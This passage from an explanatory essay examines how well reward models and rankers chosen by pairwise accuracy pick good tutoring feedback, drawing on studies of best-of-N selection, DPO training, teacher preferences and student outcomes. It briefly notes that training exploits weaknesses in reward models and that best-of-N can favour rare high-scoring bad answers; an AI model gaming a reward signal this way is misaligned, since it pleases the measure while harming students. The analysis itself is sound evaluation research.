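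Another option is to take all the candidates from one model, as in IF-RewardBench, so that the source can't reveal the order. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with questions that have checkable answers, generating 32 answers to each. They then tested whether reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The best was right on 69% of pairs. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably scores answers by length, was right on only 46%, so length can't explain the better result.

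If GPT-4 usually writes the best reply, a ranker that has learned only the usual order of the sources will put GPT-4's reply first even when GPT-4 has misread the student's answer. A school could get the same result without a ranker by always using GPT-4.

### Does a more accurate ranker choose better text?

In an idealised case, accuracy determines how much a ranker improves best-of-N selection. Suppose a ranker's score is the true quality plus noise, both normally distributed and independent of each other. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, start from this model. (They are not the team behind IF-RewardBench.) The correlation ρ between score and quality then follows from pairwise accuracy:

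ρ = sin[π × (accuracy − 1/2)]

For any N, best-of-N selection with this ranker achieves a fraction ρ of the improvement from a perfect ranker. The fraction is 31% at an accuracy of 0.6, 59% at 0.7, 81% at 0.8 and 95% at 0.9. With five drafts, a perfect ranker picks a draft that is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with 0.94 for a ranker with an accuracy of 0.8.

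Real errors don't behave like independent noise, so Wen and colleagues tested the relationship by experiment. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the "golden" judge of quality while the other nine acted as rankers. They used each ranker in two ways, to choose the best of n answers and to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The outcome was the share of the possible gain that the ranker achieved:

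(result with the ranker − result without it) / (result with the golden judge − result without it)

If the average golden score is 2 without selection, 3.5 with the ranker and 4 with the golden judge, the share is 0.75.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate rankers usually gave better results, but some rankers with similar accuracy gave quite different results. The experiment may understate the effect of systematic biases, because the golden judge was a reward model and the rankers differed mainly in how many random label errors they had trained on.

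Some of the results bear on how to test feedback rankers. Measuring agreement on five answers per prompt predicted the outcome slightly better than measuring it on two, with the correlation for best-of-n rising from 0.635 to about 0.665. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, which supports FEAT's design. But accuracy in one subject didn't always predict the outcome in another. The outcome of best-of-n on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 with accuracy on programming pairs. A ranker that agrees with annotators on reading comprehension may therefore be a poor choice for mathematics homework.

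Frick and colleagues tested the link with human votes. A small Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, the researchers used DPO to train a copy of the Llama model on pairs made from the top-scoring answer and one from a random place in the ranking. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing these copies and three unmodified models, without knowing which was which.

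Pairwise accuracy on earlier human votes predicted the new votes better than the other measures. Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the final scores. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures probably inflates the correlation. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model.

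Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation had almost no predictive value in Frick and colleagues' experiment. The experiment used them to compare overall rankings of 20 language models rather than rankings of the answers to one prompt, so the result isn't a reason to avoid them for feedback.

Frick and colleagues chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, but four of the nine trained models ended up slightly below the original Llama model. Among these reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse outcomes. The measure that predicted human votes was accuracy on other human votes from the same website. The corresponding result for tutoring would be that agreement with teachers predicts teachers' approval, which would not show that students learn more.

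More recent work confirms that a ranker's own scores are no guide to the value of its choices. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an older reward model to choose among answers to school mathematics problems. As the pool of answers grew, the average score of the chosen answer kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Such a fall happens when the ranker gives its highest scores to some bad answers, which are rare but turn up more often in a large pool. Independent noise can't produce it. The danger is smaller with five drafts, but a ranker that strongly favors one kind of bad comment could still make the chosen feedback worse.

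Schweisthal and colleagues didn't test whether pairwise accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N selection, although the IF-RewardBench experiment found a similar link for its own reference orders.

### When higher accuracy comes with worse writing

Accuracy counts every pair equally, although some mistakes lower the quality of the chosen feedback much more than others. Suppose one ranker misorders three pairs whose replies differ by 1 point of quality, and another misorders two pairs whose replies differ by 9 points. If a student sees the ranker's choice from each pair, the first ranker's mistakes lower the total quality by 3 points and the second's by 18, even though the second ranker is more accurate.

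Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found a trade-off of this kind in models trained with a variant of DPO. Their method uses labels that indicate which of two preference pairs has the larger difference in quality, and trains the model to keep a wider gap between the texts in that pair. In one version, they selected comparisons so that every preference pair appeared equally often as the one with the larger difference. In the other, they drew comparisons at random, which gave more weight to pairs with large differences.

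The equal version ordered 80.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 71.1% for the random version and 71.2% for ordinary DPO. Yet the random version wrote better answers. A separate reward model scored its answers above ordinary DPO's 62.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the equal version's answers. Chittepu and colleagues found that the equal version gained accuracy on pairs with small differences and lost some on pairs with large ones. They suggest that it overfitted to weak, noisy preferences.

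The advantage in accuracy also depended on the test. On RewardBench, the equal version scored 76.7% overall and the random version scored 78.9%. In a smaller experiment with labels from GPT-4.1-mini, the random version was no more accurate than ordinary DPO, at 63%, but its answers won 65% of comparisons.

Both versions wrote better than ordinary DPO, so higher accuracy didn't make the writing worse in absolute terms. These models also wrote the text themselves, and a reward model evaluated their writing, whereas FEAT's rankers only choose among existing replies. The narrower lesson for feedback is that a ranker's mistakes matter most on pairs with a large difference in quality. A test can report those mistakes separately only if annotators record how large the differences are, and FEAT's orders don't include this information.

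### Asking teachers and watching students

Teachers can compare a system's choices directly, without ranking five replies to every item. Woodrow and colleagues had ten current and former course staff compare comments on the same student answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The staff preferred comments from a DPO-trained model in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, a statistically significant difference. In the remaining 3%, they judged neither comment suitable for students. A fixed order can't record that none of the five replies is suitable, because one of them always comes first.

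This study compared two writers, but the same design would work for a ranker. Staff could compare the ranker's top choice with a draft picked at random, or with the draft from whichever source usually wins. The second comparison would show whether the ranker improves on always using that source.

Teaching assistants' choices during real grading were less clear. Woodrow and colleagues used the system in two offerings of the course. In the three rounds where both models were available and there were no technical problems, assistants chose the DPO-trained model's comments more often than GPT-4o's, by 1.5 to 13.7 percentage points. A single assistant graded all the answers to each problem, so personal taste could easily have affected these figures.

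Assistants wrote their own comments instead for 49% to 69% of answers in the same rounds. An automated judge based on GPT-4o had rated the DPO-trained model's comments above teachers' comments, at 0.72 to 0.68. Assistants may have had other reasons to write their own, such as habit, but a good rating from a model didn't mean the comments were good enough for them to use unchanged.

Students' behaviour can also supply the reference order. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, trained a ranker to predict which of two wrong options in a multiple-choice question more students would pick. Their questions on programming, databases and machine learning came from an online learning platform, where several hundred students on average had answered each one. The ranker was right on 67.5% of pairs. On a sample of 60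 pairs, it was right on 70%, while two professors averaged 71.7%.

The professors' result is a reason to be cautious about expert labels. If experts had supplied the reference order and their mistakes were independent of the ranker's, even a perfect predictor of students' choices would have scored only about 0.72. Experts may be better at judging feedback than at guessing which wrong answer students will choose, but they could also misjudge which hint a student will understand.

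Lee and colleagues used the ranker to train a model that writes wrong options, then gave 15 students a 40-question test with options from four models. Students picked the trained model's options 86 times, compared with 82 for GPT-3.5 and 45 for GPT-4o. With so few students, the difference between 86 and 82 is weak evidence that the trained model did better than GPT-3.5.

A ranker of wrong options should predict which ones students choose. Feedback is different because students may prefer a comment that gives them the answer even if another would teach them more. A better outcome to measure would be what students do next, such as whether they correct their mistake and can later solve a similar problem without help. The later problem is important because a comment that states the answer makes the correction easy. Woodrow and colleagues note that they measured neither revision nor learning.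 Chu and colleagues measured revision in their work on essays, but with small language models in place of students.

A system can collect such outcomes without a separate experiment for every ranker. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate what best-of-N selection would have achieved from records in which each user saw one ordinary answer. The basic idea is to give each recorded outcome the weight

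N × F^(N−1)

where F is the share of the model's possible answers that the ranker scores lower. With N = 5, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 3.28, and one that beats half has a weight of 0.31, because the ranker would select the first kind far more often. The full method also uses a prediction of each outcome to reduce noise, and corrects for errors in that prediction. In a simulation with N = 8, its 95% intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time. Relying on the predictions alone gave intervals that never did.

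The formula assumes that all the candidates are independent drafts from the same model or the same random mix of models. FEAT has one reply from each source, so a simpler design would suit it. A tutoring system could show each student one of the five replies at random, after a teacher had removed any harmful ones. About a fifth of the students would see the ranker's top choice, and the difference between their results and the average would measure what the ranker adds. Researchers could use the same records to test another ranker.

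Such tests need many students. Suppose 60% of students solve a later problem after a random comment, and 65% do after the ranker's choice. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 1,470 students in each group. The two courses Woodrow and colleagues worked in had 330 and 289 students. Each student answers several questions, but answers from the same student aren't independent, so they add less information than answers from new students would.

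### The case for reference orders

The main argument for reference orders is that outcomes are hard to measure. Once annotators have ranked 475 items, a developer can test every new ranker on them within minutes, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. No student has to read a bad comment for the test. Outcome data accumulate slowly, and by the time a school has enough, the models that wrote the comments may be out of date.

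Reference orders are also useful for identifying bad rankers. If the labels are right on 85% of pairs, even a perfect ranker scores 0.85, so better judgement than the annotators' can't fully explain a score of 0.55. High scores are harder to interpret, because good judgement, shared biases and recognition of the sources can all produce them. The results from Wen and colleagues and from Frick and colleagues also support using accuracy to screen rankers, though not to choose between two that score almost the same. A developer with ten rankers could discard most of them this way, and use teachers' time and students' results only to compare the rest.
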